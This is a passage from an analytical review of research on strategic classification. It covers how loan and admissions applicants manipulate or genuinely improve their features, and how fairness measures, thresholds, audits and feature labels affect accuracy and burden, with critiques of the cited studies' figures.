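Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off. In one of their examples, the two groups are the same size and each person has a single feature with a value between 0 and 1. Members of the advantaged group are qualified at 0.4 or above, and members of the disadvantaged group at 0.3 or above. The researchers allow different cutoffs because test scores can understate a disadvantaged group's ability. The institution chooses the subsidy and the threshold, balancing its errors against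 the money it spends.

| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the disadvantaged group's costs that the institution pays | 0% | 44% |
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Lowest starting value that can gain acceptance, advantaged group | 0.272 | 0.400 |
| Lowest starting value that can gain acceptance, disadvantaged group | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| Cost to a disadvantaged person who starts at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

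Without the subsidy, the institution sets a low threshold to avoid rejecting qualified people from the disadvantaged group, even though this lets in some unqualified people from the other group. The subsidy helps the disadvantaged group reach a higher threshold, so the institution raises it to keep those unqualified people out. The institution makes fewer mistakes overall, but nobody in either group is better off. Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group now miss out, and those who still get in pay more, even after the subsidy.

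Hu and colleagues give further examples under other assumptions, including one where the institution considers wrongful rejection twice as bad as wrongful acceptance. They don't argue that subsidies always backfire, and an institution can prevent this by committing to judge people as it did before the subsidy. They also find cases where both groups and the institution would prefer that nobody could manipulate. The subsidy result shows why a fairness measure shouldn't treat easier manipulation as a gain in opportunity while assuming that the threshold will stay the same.

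### The cost to people who are already qualified

A lender that expects manipulation can protect itself by raising its threshold, but this makes it harder for people who would have repaid to get a loan. Milli and colleagues introduced social burden to measure how much these qualified people must do, on average, to be accepted. Barrainkua and colleagues later applied the measure to recourse.

Suppose an applicant can raise her estimated chance of repaying by 0.1 for every 0.5 she spends, without changing her real chance, and acceptance is worth 1 to her. Someone whose real chance is 0.5 could then raise the estimate to 0.7. A lender that wants only applicants with a real chance of at least 0.5 would therefore set its threshold at 0.7. An applicant with a real chance of 0.6 would have to spend 0.5 on manipulation to get a loan that she could have had for nothing if the lender had ignored the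 risk of manipulation.

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict between accuracy and social burden is general in their model. Raising the threshold never reduces the burden, and an institution can be more accurate than a threshold of 0.5 would make it only by increasing the burden. They recommend a threshold between the one that ignores manipulation and the one that is most accurate once people manipulate.

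If qualified people in two groups have the same features but every change costs one group κ times as much, the gap in social burden is

(κ − 1) × the other group's burden.

For example, changing a feature might be 1.5 times as burdensome for one group as for another. If a stricter threshold doubles the less burdened group's burden from 0.2 to 0.4, the other group's rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the gap doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Such a difference could arise if a lender or advertiser used social media presence as a feature. Milli and colleagues note that wealthy people can buy followers, while others have to build an audience.

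A gap can also arise when both groups face the same costs. In the 2003 American credit data, black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues assumed that each extra point costs everyone the same amount, and found a greater burden on black borrowers than on white borrowers. The gap grew as the threshold rose, and grew faster when the researchers assumed higher costs for black borrowers. The difference in scores comes from the data, but the size of the gap depends on assumed costs, because nobody measured what it costs to raise a score.

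The usual fairness requirements do not solve this problem. Keswani and Celis prove that a classifier can accept the same share of each group and still leave the disadvantaged group facing higher manipulation costs. They therefore limit the difference in these costs between groups when training a classifier. In tests on credit score and census income data, this reduced manipulation costs for the minority group.

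### When manipulation corrects a mistake

Keswani and Celis want to equalise opportunities to manipulate because they see manipulation as a way for people to defend themselves against bad decisions. In one of their examples, two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit each receive a $1,200 stimulus cheque from the US government. The first uses all of it to pay off debt, while the second pays off $600 of debt and saves the rest. The first person gets a higher credit score because she is using less of her credit limit, although the two are arguably equally likely to repay a loan. If the second person moved her savings into her card account to raise her score, she would be correcting an error in her score.

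In another example, automated moderation on social media hides posts by black activists because they contain words associated with race. The activists change some of the words or post screenshots instead. The posts were inoffensive both before and after the change, so the manipulation makes the decision more accurate. König and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that gaming may be justified when a classifier serves a morally questionable purpose.

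This argument is strong for people who are already qualified. If the applicant who was 1.5 points short would repay, the lowest-effort mix lets her correct the lender's error with an effort of 0.61. Improving instead would take more than twice the effort and give her qualifications she doesn't need. Excluding manipulable features from every measure of effort would also hide some of the effort she needs to correct the lender's mistake.

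Whether manipulation does more good than harm depends partly on how many rejected people are qualified. In the hospital example, about 5 per cent of the rejected visitors were free of Covid. The advice to take cough drops got them correctly admitted, but it also got 19 infected people admitted for each of them. In the 2003 lending data, by contrast, most people just below the usual cutoff did not default, so most of those who manipulated their way past it would have been good borrowers. A lender might still object, since one default can cost more than the lender earns on several good loans.

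Changes to manipulable features should therefore count as effort in measures of social burden but not in measures of equal improvability. Social burden covers people who are already qualified, for whom such changes are real effort spent correcting a wrong decision. Equal improvability concerns who could become qualified, and such changes cannot make anyone qualified.

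## Should a classifier drop manipulable features that predict well?

A lender that leaves manipulable features out of its classifier gives applicants no reason to change them, but it also loses the information they carry. If the number of credit cards a person has predicts default well when applicants don't manipulate it, a lender that drops this feature will refuse some good borrowers and accept some bad ones.

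### The designer's options

Chen and colleagues compare four ways of designing a classifier for people who may respond to it:

- Ignore adaptation, and fit the classifier to past records as if nobody would respond.
- Drop the manipulable features, and fit an ordinary classifier to the rest.
- Resist all change, by expecting everyone to make their best response and treating improvement and manipulation alike.
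- Reward improvement while resisting manipulation, which is their own method.

A lender can also keep a manipulable feature but give it less weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2020) gives credit scores, search rankings and product reviews as examples of data that people manipulate.

The best-response formula shows how much lowering the weight on the manipulable feature can help. In the earlier example, the improvable and manipulable features each had a weight of 1, and manipulation was easier than improvement. The table keeps the weight on the improvable feature at 1.

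| Weight on the manipulable feature | Largest gap a person will close by manipulation alone | Share of points gained that comes from improvement, in the cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points | 44% |
| 0 | None | 100% |

Halving the weight keeps some of the feature's predictive value and more than doubles the share of the gain that is real.

### The training objective, term by term

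Chen and colleagues' method chooses the weights that minimise

Pr(h(x_M) ≠ y) + λ × Pr(h(x_I) ≠ +1).

Here h is the classifier's decision, with +1 for acceptance, and y is the person's true outcome before any change. Her features become x_M after her best response if she can change only the manipulable ones, and x_I if she can change only the improvable ones.

The manipulation term, Pr(h(x_M) ≠ y), is the error rate if everyone responds by manipulating. The improvement term, Pr(h(x_I) ≠ +1), is the share of people the classifier would still reject if they could improve but not manipulate. The weight λ sets how much the improvement term counts. If λ is close to zero, the method only resists manipulation. If λ is very large, the best solution is to accept everyone, because the improvement term penalises every rejection, even of people who would default.

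For a linear score, each term depends on how far people can move. With equal weights in the example, a person will close a gap of up to 4.5 points by manipulating and up to 2 points by improving. To keep the manipulation term low, people who would default should be more than 4.5 points short, and people who would repay should be at most 4.5 points short. To keep the improvement term low, as many people as possible should be within 2 points of acceptance. Moving weight from the manipulable feature to the improvable one reduces the gap people will close by manipulating and increases the gap they will close by improving, so it can lower both terms. The researchers replace the error counts with a smooth loss so that a computer can search for good weights.

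They call the error after pure manipulation a worst case, but by their own formula it isn't quite the worst. Someone who mixes the two kinds of change will close a gap of up to 4.9 points, so a few people whom the manipulation term counts as too far from acceptance could still get accepted.

The improvement term's larger weakness is that it counts acceptances rather than better outcomes. Chen and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same after people change their features.

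Even a correctly labelled feature can have a weight that rewards the wrong change. In one credit example, the classifier would have accepted a rejected person for lowering their education level by one step and having one fewer month of low spending. Adding a penalty on classifiers that reward forbidden changes, such as losing a qualification, fixed this. The person would then have been accepted for clearing an overdue month.

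Other designers may want to adjust more than one setting. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) gives separate weights to the benefit of successful improvement, the loss from failed improvement and the loss from manipulation. A lender that cares only about the benefit of improvement may publish a rule that encourages many people to try to improve, although the lender still bears the losses when they fail.

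### What dropping features cost in four data sets

Chen and colleagues tested the four options on data about credit card repayment (20,000 people), US census income (Adult, 48,842 people), German loans (1,000 people) and spam (Spambase, 4,601 emails). Each table cell gives the error rate before anyone adapts, then the rate after everyone makes their manipulating best response.

| Data | Ignore adaptation | Drop features | Resist all change | Reward improvement |
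|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 29.52% → 34.69% | 29.66% → 29.66% | 29.86% → 36.85% | 29.60% → 29.41% |
| Adult | 23.05% → 49.15% | 33.55% → 33.55% | 24.94% → 28.62% | 27.22% → 28.98% |
| German | 30.85% → 39.30% | 36.10% → 36.10% | 33.25% → 37.10% | 34.70% → 34.15% |
| Spambase | 7.11% → 38.88% | 10.18% → 10.18% | 11.52% → 16.07% | 14.37% → 14.70% |

On the Adult dataset, dropping the manipulable features adds about 105 errors per 1,000 people before anyone adapts. Once people do adapt, dropping them is much better than ignoring manipulation, which leaves the classifier wrong almost half the time. But the two methods that keep the features and account for manipulation make about 46 to 49 fewer errors per 1,000 people than dropping them does.

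On Credit, dropping the features barely raises the error rate, presumably because the remaining features carry much the same information. On Spambase, dropping them gives the lowest error rate of any method after manipulation, 10.18 per cent compared with 14.70 per cent for Chen and colleagues' method. On German, the results are too close to show which of the two methods is better, since both error rates varied by about 2 to 3 percentage points between test runs.

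So the case for keeping manipulable features rests mainly on the Adult dataset. A lender can check whether its data are more like Adult or Credit by fitting a classifier with and without these features. Once the lender has labelled which features are manipulable, this comparison requires no causal knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also report an "improvement rate" for each classifier.

| Data | Ignore adaptation | Drop features | Resist all change | Reward improvement |
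|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 43.70% | 40.82% | 34.62% | 55.50% |
| Adult | 26.04% | 61.68% | 31.93% | 52.07% |
| German | 31.70% | 34.00% | 29.10% | 53.00% |
| Spambase | 27.50% | 16.88% | 18.22% | 39.84% |

Their method has the highest rate on three data sets. On Adult, dropping features gives a higher rate, though with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

The improvement rate is the share of people with a bad true outcome whom the classifier would accept after they made their best response with improvable features. It does not measure how many people improved, because nobody in the four data sets changed anything and the researchers had no later outcomes to observe. It also includes people whom the classifier already accepts by mistake, so a classifier that accepted everyone would have an improvement rate of 100 per cent even if nobody improved.

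This makes it hard to tell whether the classifier encourages people to improve or is just more lenient. When the researchers raised λ from 0.01 to 10, the improvement rate and the error after manipulation both generally rose in all four data sets, as they would if the classifier were simply accepting more people. In the 2023 journal version, Chen and colleagues again conclude that their method leads to more improvement while matching the accuracy of existing approaches.

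### When a feature has the wrong label

How well dropping features works depends on how accurately they are labelled. Chen and colleagues tested wrong labels on artificial data, where they knew which features caused the outcome. They labelled a manipulable feature as improvable in one run and an improvable feature as manipulable in another. The table shows error before anyone adapts.

| Labels | Ignore adaptation | Drop features | Resist all change | Reward improvement |
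|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10.29% | 28.00% | 11.91% | 10.19% |
| A manipulable feature labelled improvable | 11.39% | 10.52% | 11.26% | 11.04% |
| An improvable feature labelled manipulable | 10.58% | 35.77% | 29.52% | 10.80% |

Dropping manipulable features is the option most sensitive to how features are labelled. With correct labels, the classifier loses a feature that predicts very well, and mislabelling that feature as improvable, which keeps it in, brings the error back down to 10.52 per cent. If an improvable feature is mislabelled as manipulable, the designer drops a real cause of the outcome and the error rises to 35.77 per cent. Chen and colleagues' rule of treating features with unknown effects as manipulable makes the second mistake more likely, so a designer who follows the rule has a reason not to drop every feature it covers.

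After adaptation, their own method had an error of 20.61 per cent with correct labels, and 25.30 and 23.58 per cent in the two runs with wrong labels. They conclude that it outperforms the alternatives even when some labels are wrong, but an alternative had a lower error in both of those runs. Dropping manipulable features gave an error of 10.53 per cent when a manipulable feature was mislabelled as improvable, and ignoring adaptation gave 12.37 per cent when an improvable feature was mislabelled as manipulable.

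These later figures are hard to interpret. A designer who ignores adaptation never uses the labels, so wrong labels should make little difference to the classifier. Yet the classifier's error after adaptation fell from 35.79 to 12.37 per cent when one label changed. The wrong labels seem to have changed the test as well as the training. If so, the results don't show how a labelling mistake would affect a real lender.

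### Raising the threshold on a single score

A lender that buys a ready-made credit score cannot remove the part that people manipulate, but it can change its approval threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models manipulation and improvement as actions instead of sorting features. Each applicant can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Manipulation and improvement both raise her score by an uncertain amount, but only improvement changes her true outcome, and in the model it always makes an unqualified person qualified. Improvement costs more than manipulation and tends to raise the score more.

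In their simulations, scores run from 0 to 1. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's payoff, while manipulation subtracts 0.2 and improvement subtracts 0.3. Manipulation raises the score by between 0.07 and 0.45, and improvement raises an unqualified person's score by between 0.45 and 0.85. Someone 0.05 short of the threshold will succeed either way, so she chooses manipulation because it subtracts less. At about 0.11 short, manipulation has a 10 per cent chance of failing, which cancels out its 0.1 advantage. Improvement is the better choice from there until she is about 0.7 short, when neither action is worthwhile.

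| Threshold | Unqualified people who manipulate | Unqualified people who improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Scores from 0.39 to 0.50 | Scores below 0.39 |
| 0.6 | Scores from 0.49 to 0.60 | Scores below 0.49 |
| 0.7 | Scores from 0.59 to 0.70 | Scores below 0.59 |

If the lender raises its threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, an unqualified person who scores 0.55 switches from manipulating to improving. An unqualified person who scores 0.65 used to get a loan without doing anything and now has to manipulate to get one. Unqualified people are rarer at higher scores, so more people usually switch to improving than start manipulating.

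Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under certain assumptions about scores and costs, a lender that anticipates these responses sets a higher threshold than one that does not. Fewer unqualified people then get loans through manipulation, and if the cost of improvement is low enough, more people get loans through improvement. But a larger number of qualified people also have to manipulate their features to get a loan. If the cost of improvement is so high that nobody chooses it, a higher threshold reduces manipulation by unqualified people without making anyone better qualified.

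They then ran simulations with American credit score data. A lender that anticipated borrowers' responses got more improvement from unqualified people, both black and white, than one that ignored those responses. When most people in a group were unqualified, however, the lender that anticipated responses set a *lower* threshold than the other. The theorem's assumptions about how scores are distributed did not hold in these data.

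The simulations probably overstate how much people can improve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that genuine improvements, such as paying on time, add about 45 to 85 points to a credit score, while manipulation, such as paying for a link to someone else's account, adds about 7 to 45. On a scale from 300 to 850, the genuine improvements cover 8 to 15 per cent of the range. The simulated improvements cover 45 to 85 per cent, so people far below the threshold can reach it in one step, which few real borrowers could do.

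### If every change has some real effect

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* reaches a similar conclusion about strictness without separating manipulation from improvement. Like Chen and colleagues, it assumes that the relationship between features and outcomes does not change. For a single feature, the most accurate threshold then lies between the one that ignores adaptation and the one that resists it completely, inclusive.

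Suppose a person's score equals her chance of repaying, applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each applicant can raise her score by up to 0.2. If nobody raised their score, a threshold of 0.5 would misclassify about 25 per cent of applicants. When applicants raise their scores to meet the threshold, it misclassifies about 27 per cent, because everyone who starts between 0.3 and 0.5 moves to exactly 0.5 and has only an even chance of repaying. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the error rate to about 24 per cent, and raising it to 0.7 reduces it to about 23 per cent.

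The paper proves that, in its model, the best classifier designed to resist all change is never less accurate than the best one that ignores adaptation. A lender that cannot estimate how changes affect repayment would therefore be safer with the stricter, change-resistant classifier. Sharma and Sun explain why, for cases where all effort is real improvement. If a test cutoff is too low, some people improve just enough to pass but are still unqualified. If it is too high, everyone who passes is qualified, and people who were already qualified can improve until they pass.

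That last step requires qualified people to be able to reach the higher cutoff, and it treats their extra effort as free.

Experiments in the same paper show how much anticipating improvement might add. On one set of US income data, a classifier that ignored adaptation had an error of 40.6 per cent after people responded, compared with 19.5 per cent for one that resisted all change and 6.4 per cent for one that anticipated improvement. On law school data, resisting all change did far worse than ignoring adaptation, with errors of 30.07 and 5.28 per cent respectively. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the best possible classifiers and not the ones that a training method finds. The researchers had to simulate the outcomes after adaptation from a model of the original data, so the 6.4 per cent error depends on the assumption that people's changes really do improve their outcomes.

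### When a fairness constraint weakens the incentive to improve

Lowering a classifier's threshold can discourage improvement. Lenders often satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity by lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raising it for the other. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, this reduces improvement in the disadvantaged group and increases it in the advantaged group, as long as both thresholds are in the range where raising them increases improvement. This happens even if both groups face the same costs.

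Suppose the lender lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5. An unqualified person who scores 0.45 would have improved to reach the old threshold, but the new one is close enough to reach by manipulation. Someone who scores 0.55 now gets a loan without doing anything. This helps a qualified person, who no longer has to make up for a score that understates her qualifications, but an unqualified person may get a loan that she cannot repay.

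In the credit data, about 34 per cent of black borrowers and 76 per cent of white borrowers were initially qualified. A lender that did not anticipate how borrowers would respond had to lower the threshold for black borrowers a lot to meet demographic parity. Many of them got loans without changing anything, others manipulated their features, and fewer became qualified than if the lender had applied no fairness constraint. A lender that anticipated responses lowered the threshold only modestly, because it expected some people to improve, and more black borrowers became qualified. The two lenders' thresholds differed less under equal opportunity.

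It may also matter whether applicants know about the constraint. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work in which people in the advantaged group adapt to a published constraint, leaving a wider gap between groups than an ordinary classifier would. But Lv, Zheng and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding the constraint leads to fewer qualified people being accepted and higher manipulation costs for both groups. They suggest publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies, so that applicants work it out from repeated decisions. This would suit a platform that people use every week better than a lender they apply to once every few years.

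### Encouraging desirable changes fairly

*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) constrains the incentives instead of the acceptance rates. An outside party, such as a regulator, gives each feature a desirability score. The decision-maker looks for the most accurate rule under which the desirable effort of two groups differs by at most a tolerance β.

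A change can improve the outcome a classifier predicts and still be undesirable. For example, if a video platform predicts clicks, a clickbait title may really increase them, but the platform may not want to encourage such titles because a reputation for clickbait could put off advertisers. Sorting features into improvable and manipulable ones does not account for whether a change is desirable.

In the model, effort on a feature rises with the reward for it and falls with its cost. It also depends on how changing one feature affects others, and on what people can learn about the rule from members of their own group. With one feature and full information, effort is the feature's weight divided by its cost. Suppose education has a weight of 0.6, and its cost is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The groups then put in 0.6 and 0.3 units of effort, a difference of 0.3. To reduce the difference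 to 0.1, the decision-maker has to cut the weight to 0.2, which lowers effort to 0.2 and 0.1.

Both groups now have less reason to study. A rule that ignored education would meet any tolerance, since neither group would make any effort. Anyone using this measure should therefore also check how much desirable effort the rule encourages in each group.

Efthymiou and colleagues derived upper limits on the accuracy a decision-maker can lose for a given tolerance. They then measured the actual loss on the Adult data, treating education, occupation and type of employer as desirable features and dividing people by age, country or education. Accuracy generally fell most under the education split, where the loss also shrank most slowly as they relaxed the tolerance. People with more and less education differ in exactly the features that the rule is meant to encourage, so equalising their incentives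 restricts the weights that predict best. Making costs differ between groups increased the loss under strict tolerances for the age and country splits too, but the loss shrank quickly as the tolerance grew.

The researchers also considered a one-sided version, which limits how far incentives can favour the privileged group but allows any difference in the other direction. This version is harder to compute, so they search a smaller set of rules that all meet the requirement, which lowers accuracy further.

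### Checking a feature or paying for improvement

A lender can keep a manipulable feature and check whether the values applicants report are true. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (2024) describes a 2021 proposal by Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik to use audits to discourage manipulation, which makes improvement the more attractive choice.

With the costs in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's simulations, a few audits might be enough to deter manipulation. An applicant just below the threshold gains 0.8 by manipulating and 0.7 by improving, after subtracting the cost. If the lender audits a share q of applicants, and every audit detects manipulation and leads to rejection, her expected gain from manipulating falls to 0.8 − q, so she will improve once q is above 10 per cent. If the lender also fined the applicants it caught, it could audit fewer people.

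A subsidy for improvement could also change her choice. In this example, any subsidy above 0.1 would make improvement cheaper than manipulation. *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies how such subsidies affect people's skills and the differences in acceptance rates between groups. Unlike the subsidies for manipulation that Hu and colleagues studied, these pay for changes that make people better qualified.

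Audits work for only some manipulable features. They can reveal that an applicant overstated her income, so a lender that verifies income has little reason to drop it. But if she closed two credit cards to improve her score, an audit would only confirm that she now has three. The lender could use the number of cards she had a year ago, which would defeat last-minute changes but not changes made well in advance. For features like this, lowering the weight is more promising, and dropping the feature makes sense if the others predict almost as well.

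Checks also require effort from people who told the truth. A cleaner paid in cash may need weeks to document an income that a salaried employee can prove with one payslip. If cash work is more common in one group, that group faces a heavier burden. A measure based only on feature changes would not capture this burden, because nobody's income has changed.

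## How are features sorted in lending?

Before dropping manipulable features or giving them less weight, one must decide which features are manipulable. Chen et al. and Guldogan et al. used the same set of 1,000 German loans but classified several features differently. Fang et al. sorted the features of American mortgages by whether an applicant could change them, but did not consider whether the change would affect repayment, so their changeable features can be either improvable or manipulable.

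| Feature | Chen and colleagues, German loans | Guldogan and colleagues, German loans | Fang and colleagues, US mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Improvable | Not listed | Fixed |
| Savings and checking accounts | Improvable | Improvable | Not in the data |
| Housing | Fixed | Improvable | Not in the data |
| Type of job | Fixed | Improvable | Not in the data |
| Loan amount | Manipulable | Not listed | Changeable |
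| Loan purpose | Manipulable | Not listed | Fixed |
| Second borrower | Improvable | Not listed | Changeable |

"Not listed" means the feature is not one of the four Guldogan and colleagues call improvable. Missed payments are not in the mortgage data, but Fang and colleagues give delinquency history as an example of something that no future effort can improve.

### Which labels are defensible?

Missed payments are hard to label because the phrase can mean either payments that are overdue now or a history of late payments. A borrower can catch up on overdue payments, and having less overdue debt should make a new loan easier to repay. The German data record past delays, which a borrower can't change, so "fixed" is the better label for them. Chen and colleagues seem to make the same distinction in separate data on credit card customers, where they label the number of overdue payments improvable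 and a history of overdue payments fixed.

A wrong label can lead to advice that nobody can follow. Chen and colleagues describe a 24-year-old who rents a home and wants to borrow 4,308 marks over 48 months. Their classifier would accept the applicant after four changes: one fewer missed payment, one fewer dependant, a loan one mark smaller and a repayment period one month shorter. They label the first two changes improvable, although the applicant cannot erase a missed payment and should not have to stop supporting someone. They label the last two manipulable, and together these would raise the monthly payment from about 90 marks to 92 before interest.

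Loan amount fits the definition of an improvable feature better than a manipulable one. Someone who borrows 3,000 marks instead of 4,308 over the same period owes less each month and should find the loan easier to repay. However, borrowing less makes the loan safer without improving the borrower's finances, so anyone using a fairness measure that counts it as improvement should also report how much less money people would receive.

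The right label for loan purpose depends on whether the lender checks it. An applicant for a small personal loan can write "furniture" instead of "holiday" on the form, so purpose is manipulable there. In the mortgage data, the purposes are buying a home and several kinds of refinancing. A first-time buyer has no mortgage to refinance, so Fang and colleagues reasonably call purpose fixed. Homeowners may have more choice, since some can refinance without taking out extra cash.

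Whether housing and jobs count as improvable depends on how much time people have. Few applicants could buy a home or learn a skilled trade while a loan application is open, but some could over several years. A skilled job usually pays more, so it is reasonable to call job type improvable over that longer period. The case for housing is weaker because, although an owner may have an asset to fall back on, someone who has just spent their savings on a deposit could be less able to repay another loan. The label can also affect comparisons between groups. Guldogan and colleagues compare people on either side of thirty, and if younger people rent more often, calling housing improvable gives more of them an apparent route to acceptance.

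Adding a second borrower can make repayment more likely, because that person also owes the debt and may have an income. That makes it defensible to call this feature improvable for the loan as a whole. But the first applicant's finances stay the same, and only people who know someone willing and able to share the debt have this option.

### Measuring effort in 9,195 mortgages

To compare women and men, Fang and colleagues combined two sources. Lenders' reports under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) include applicants' gender but not whether they repaid. Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, publishes repayment records without borrowers' gender. The researchers matched 30-year fixed-rate loans across the two sources by area, occupancy, purpose, balance and interest rate, and kept only unique matches. This produced 16,250 loans from 2018, of which 3,794 listed the borrower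 as a woman and 5,401 as a man.

About 93 per cent of both women and men never fell 90 days behind, and the two groups' average credit scores were almost identical. Women's reported incomes averaged $88,000 and men's $131,000, though a few very high incomes raise these averages. Women also took out smaller loans and borrowed a smaller share of the property's value.

The researchers trained a classifier without gender as an input, then calculated the least effort each rejected person would need to reach a score of 0.5. The effort formula is the same as in Guldogan and colleagues' admissions example, which weights each feature by how hard it is to change, except that it measures continuous features in standard deviations. In the comparison of women and men, credit score, debt-to-income ratio, loan balance, number of borrowers and income all had a weight of 1. Fixed features had a weight of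 100 million, which in practice rules out changing them. The loan-to-value ratio also had a weight of 100 million, because it usually falls when someone borrows less and the researchers did not want to count the same change twice.

This first measure is called feature-independent effort because it treats every change as separate. The second, causal effort, counts only what a person does directly. If a raise also lowers someone's debt ratio, the person gets the benefit of both changes but the measure counts only the effort of getting the raise. For the type of classifier in this study, the two are related by

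causal effort = feature-independent effort / γ,

as long as no limit on the possible changes gets in the way. The number γ depends on the classifier's weights and on how features affect each other, and it is the same for everyone. Suppose rejected women need 0.6 units of effort on average, rejected men need 0.4, and γ is 2. Causal effort is then 0.3 for women and 0.2 for men. The gap halves, but women still need one and a half times as much effort. With the same classifier, the causal measure therefore cannot find an inequality that the first measure misses.

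### The gap between women and men

Fang and colleagues found that rejected women needed more effort than rejected men even when the classifier accepted both groups at nearly equal rates. Requiring equal acceptance rates made no visible difference to accuracy because the ordinary classifier already came close to them.

To measure the gap, they compare the share of rejected women who could reach acceptance with the share of rejected men at each possible effort budget, then report the largest difference. This averaged 12.5 percentage points, which is the gap there would be if, for example, some budget were enough for 50 per cent of rejected men but only 37.5 per cent of rejected women. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the standard deviation across five runs was 9.3 points.

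The paper does not isolate the cause. It suggests that groups with larger loans and higher loan-to-value ratios will usually need more effort, but in these data men have the larger loans and higher ratios. Women's lower incomes are a more likely explanation.

Freddie Mac's records cover only loans that lenders granted, so the "rejected" people are borrowers whom the researchers' classifier would have rejected. Applicants whom lenders actually refused could face larger or smaller gaps.

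Most of the people the classifier rejected had kept up with their payments. It misclassified 28 per cent of borrowers, while only 7 per cent defaulted. On these average figures, even if it rejected every defaulter, at least 80 per cent of the people it rejected were qualified. The study therefore mostly measures what qualified people would have to do to overcome a mistaken rejection. This is closer to social burden than to equal improvability, so it is reasonable to count manipulable features here.

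The study follows loans from 2018 into the pandemic, when many borrowers paused their payments under relief schemes. Fang and colleagues warn that these pauses, along with disruptions in reporting, may have affected the records of who defaulted.

### What reducing the gap costs a lender

The researchers then trained classifiers with a penalty for unequal average effort. As before, a higher λ gives fairness more weight. In the table, AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted, so random guessing would score 0.5. Return is interest revenue minus expected losses, divided by a measure of unexpected losses.

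| Training | Reduction in effort gap | AUC | Yearly interest per approved loan | Expected loss per approved loan | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.724 | $9,972 | $7,251 | 0.115 |
| Feature-independent, λ = 0.8 | 60% | 0.722 | $9,401 | $7,131 | 0.103 |
| Causal, λ = 0.04 | 91% | 0.669 | $9,698 | $8,770 | 0.037 |
| Causal, λ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.665 | $9,820 | $8,885 | 0.036 |

With the feature-independent penalty, the lender earns about $570 less interest a year on each approved loan and ranks borrowers almost as well as before. Fang and colleagues think the classifier rejected more borrowers near the threshold, which would reduce both revenue and losses. If so, some of the greater equality came from refusing loans to people who would otherwise have got them.

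The causal penalty reduces the return much more, by about two-thirds, though the return stays positive, as Fang and colleagues say. The fall in the gap may also overstate the gain in equality. A classifier can reduce the gap in causal effort by giving more weight to features that affect other features. This raises γ and reduces everyone's effort, so the gap shrinks even if women still need the same multiple of men's effort. At λ = 0.04, the average gap fell by 91 per cent, but the largest difference between the two distributions fell only from 12.6 percentage points to 10.8. A second measure of the distance between the distributions rose from 0.314 to 0.375, although both measures varied a lot between runs.

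The dollar figures are better for comparing classifiers than for predicting a lender's profits, because they use the classifier's own estimates of the chance of default, which are too high. The classifier gave at least a fifth of borrowers a less than even chance of repaying, yet 93 per cent of all borrowers repaid. The high cost of the causal penalty may also depend on the type of classifier. With a support vector machine instead, both penalties cut the effort gap by about 60 to 70 per cent, while accuracy and the financial results stayed broadly stable.

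### One applicant and five plans

Fang and colleagues also use their method to advise one applicant whom the classifier rejected. The applicant has a credit score of 662, an income of $92,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 40 per cent, and is applying alone for a $205,000 loan. Each of the five plans below would lead to acceptance.

| Plan | Credit score | Debt ratio, percentage points | Loan balance | Income | Borrowers | Effort |
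|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13 | −0.8 | −$1,740 | +$25,360 | +1 | 0.1586 |
| 2 | +14 | −0.4 | −$1,920 | +$6,980 | +1 | 0.1587 |
| 3 | +12 | −1.4 | −$1,560 | +$45,410 | +1 | 0.1588 |
| 4 | +15 | −0.2 | −$2,000 | +$14,500 | +1 | 0.1588 |
| 5 | +6 | −3.1 | −$850 | +$99,320 | +1 | 0.1602 |

Plans 2 and 5 require almost the same measured effort, but they would be very different to carry out. Plan 2 requires the applicant to raise their income by about 8 per cent, while plan 5 requires them to more than double it. Compared with plan 2, plan 5 lowers the credit score target by only 8 points and the required loan reduction by only about $1,000, and it requires a larger cut in the debt ratio. If the applicant's debts stayed the same, the income increase in plan 5 would by itself cut that ratio from 40 per cent to about 19.

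The scale for income may explain this. A few very high incomes gave income a standard deviation of about $760,000, so an extra $99,000 is only 0.13 of a standard deviation, while 13 credit score points are 0.26. The researchers capped extreme incomes before training the classifier, which should have made the standard deviation much smaller, but the plans look as if income was still on roughly the original scale. For most people, the usual range of pay rises in their own occupation would be a better guide to effort than the spread of incomes among all mortgage borrowers.

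The effort of finding a second borrower also seems to be missing from the totals. The paper lists five sets of weights for different circumstances, and the lowest weight for an added borrower is 0.15. If the number of borrowers is measured in people, adding one takes at least √0.15 units of effort, or about 0.39. That is more than twice the total for any plan. Measuring the number of borrowers in standard deviations would make the figure higher, because most loans in the data have only one borrower.

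An applicant who has nobody to borrow with therefore cannot carry out any of the plans. An applicant whose partner has a good job could get both the second borrower and the extra income by adding the partner, perhaps with one form. The measure assigns both applicants the same effort. A lender could avoid this by asking applicants whether they have a possible co-borrower and producing at least one plan that doesn't need one.

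### Ways to raise a credit score

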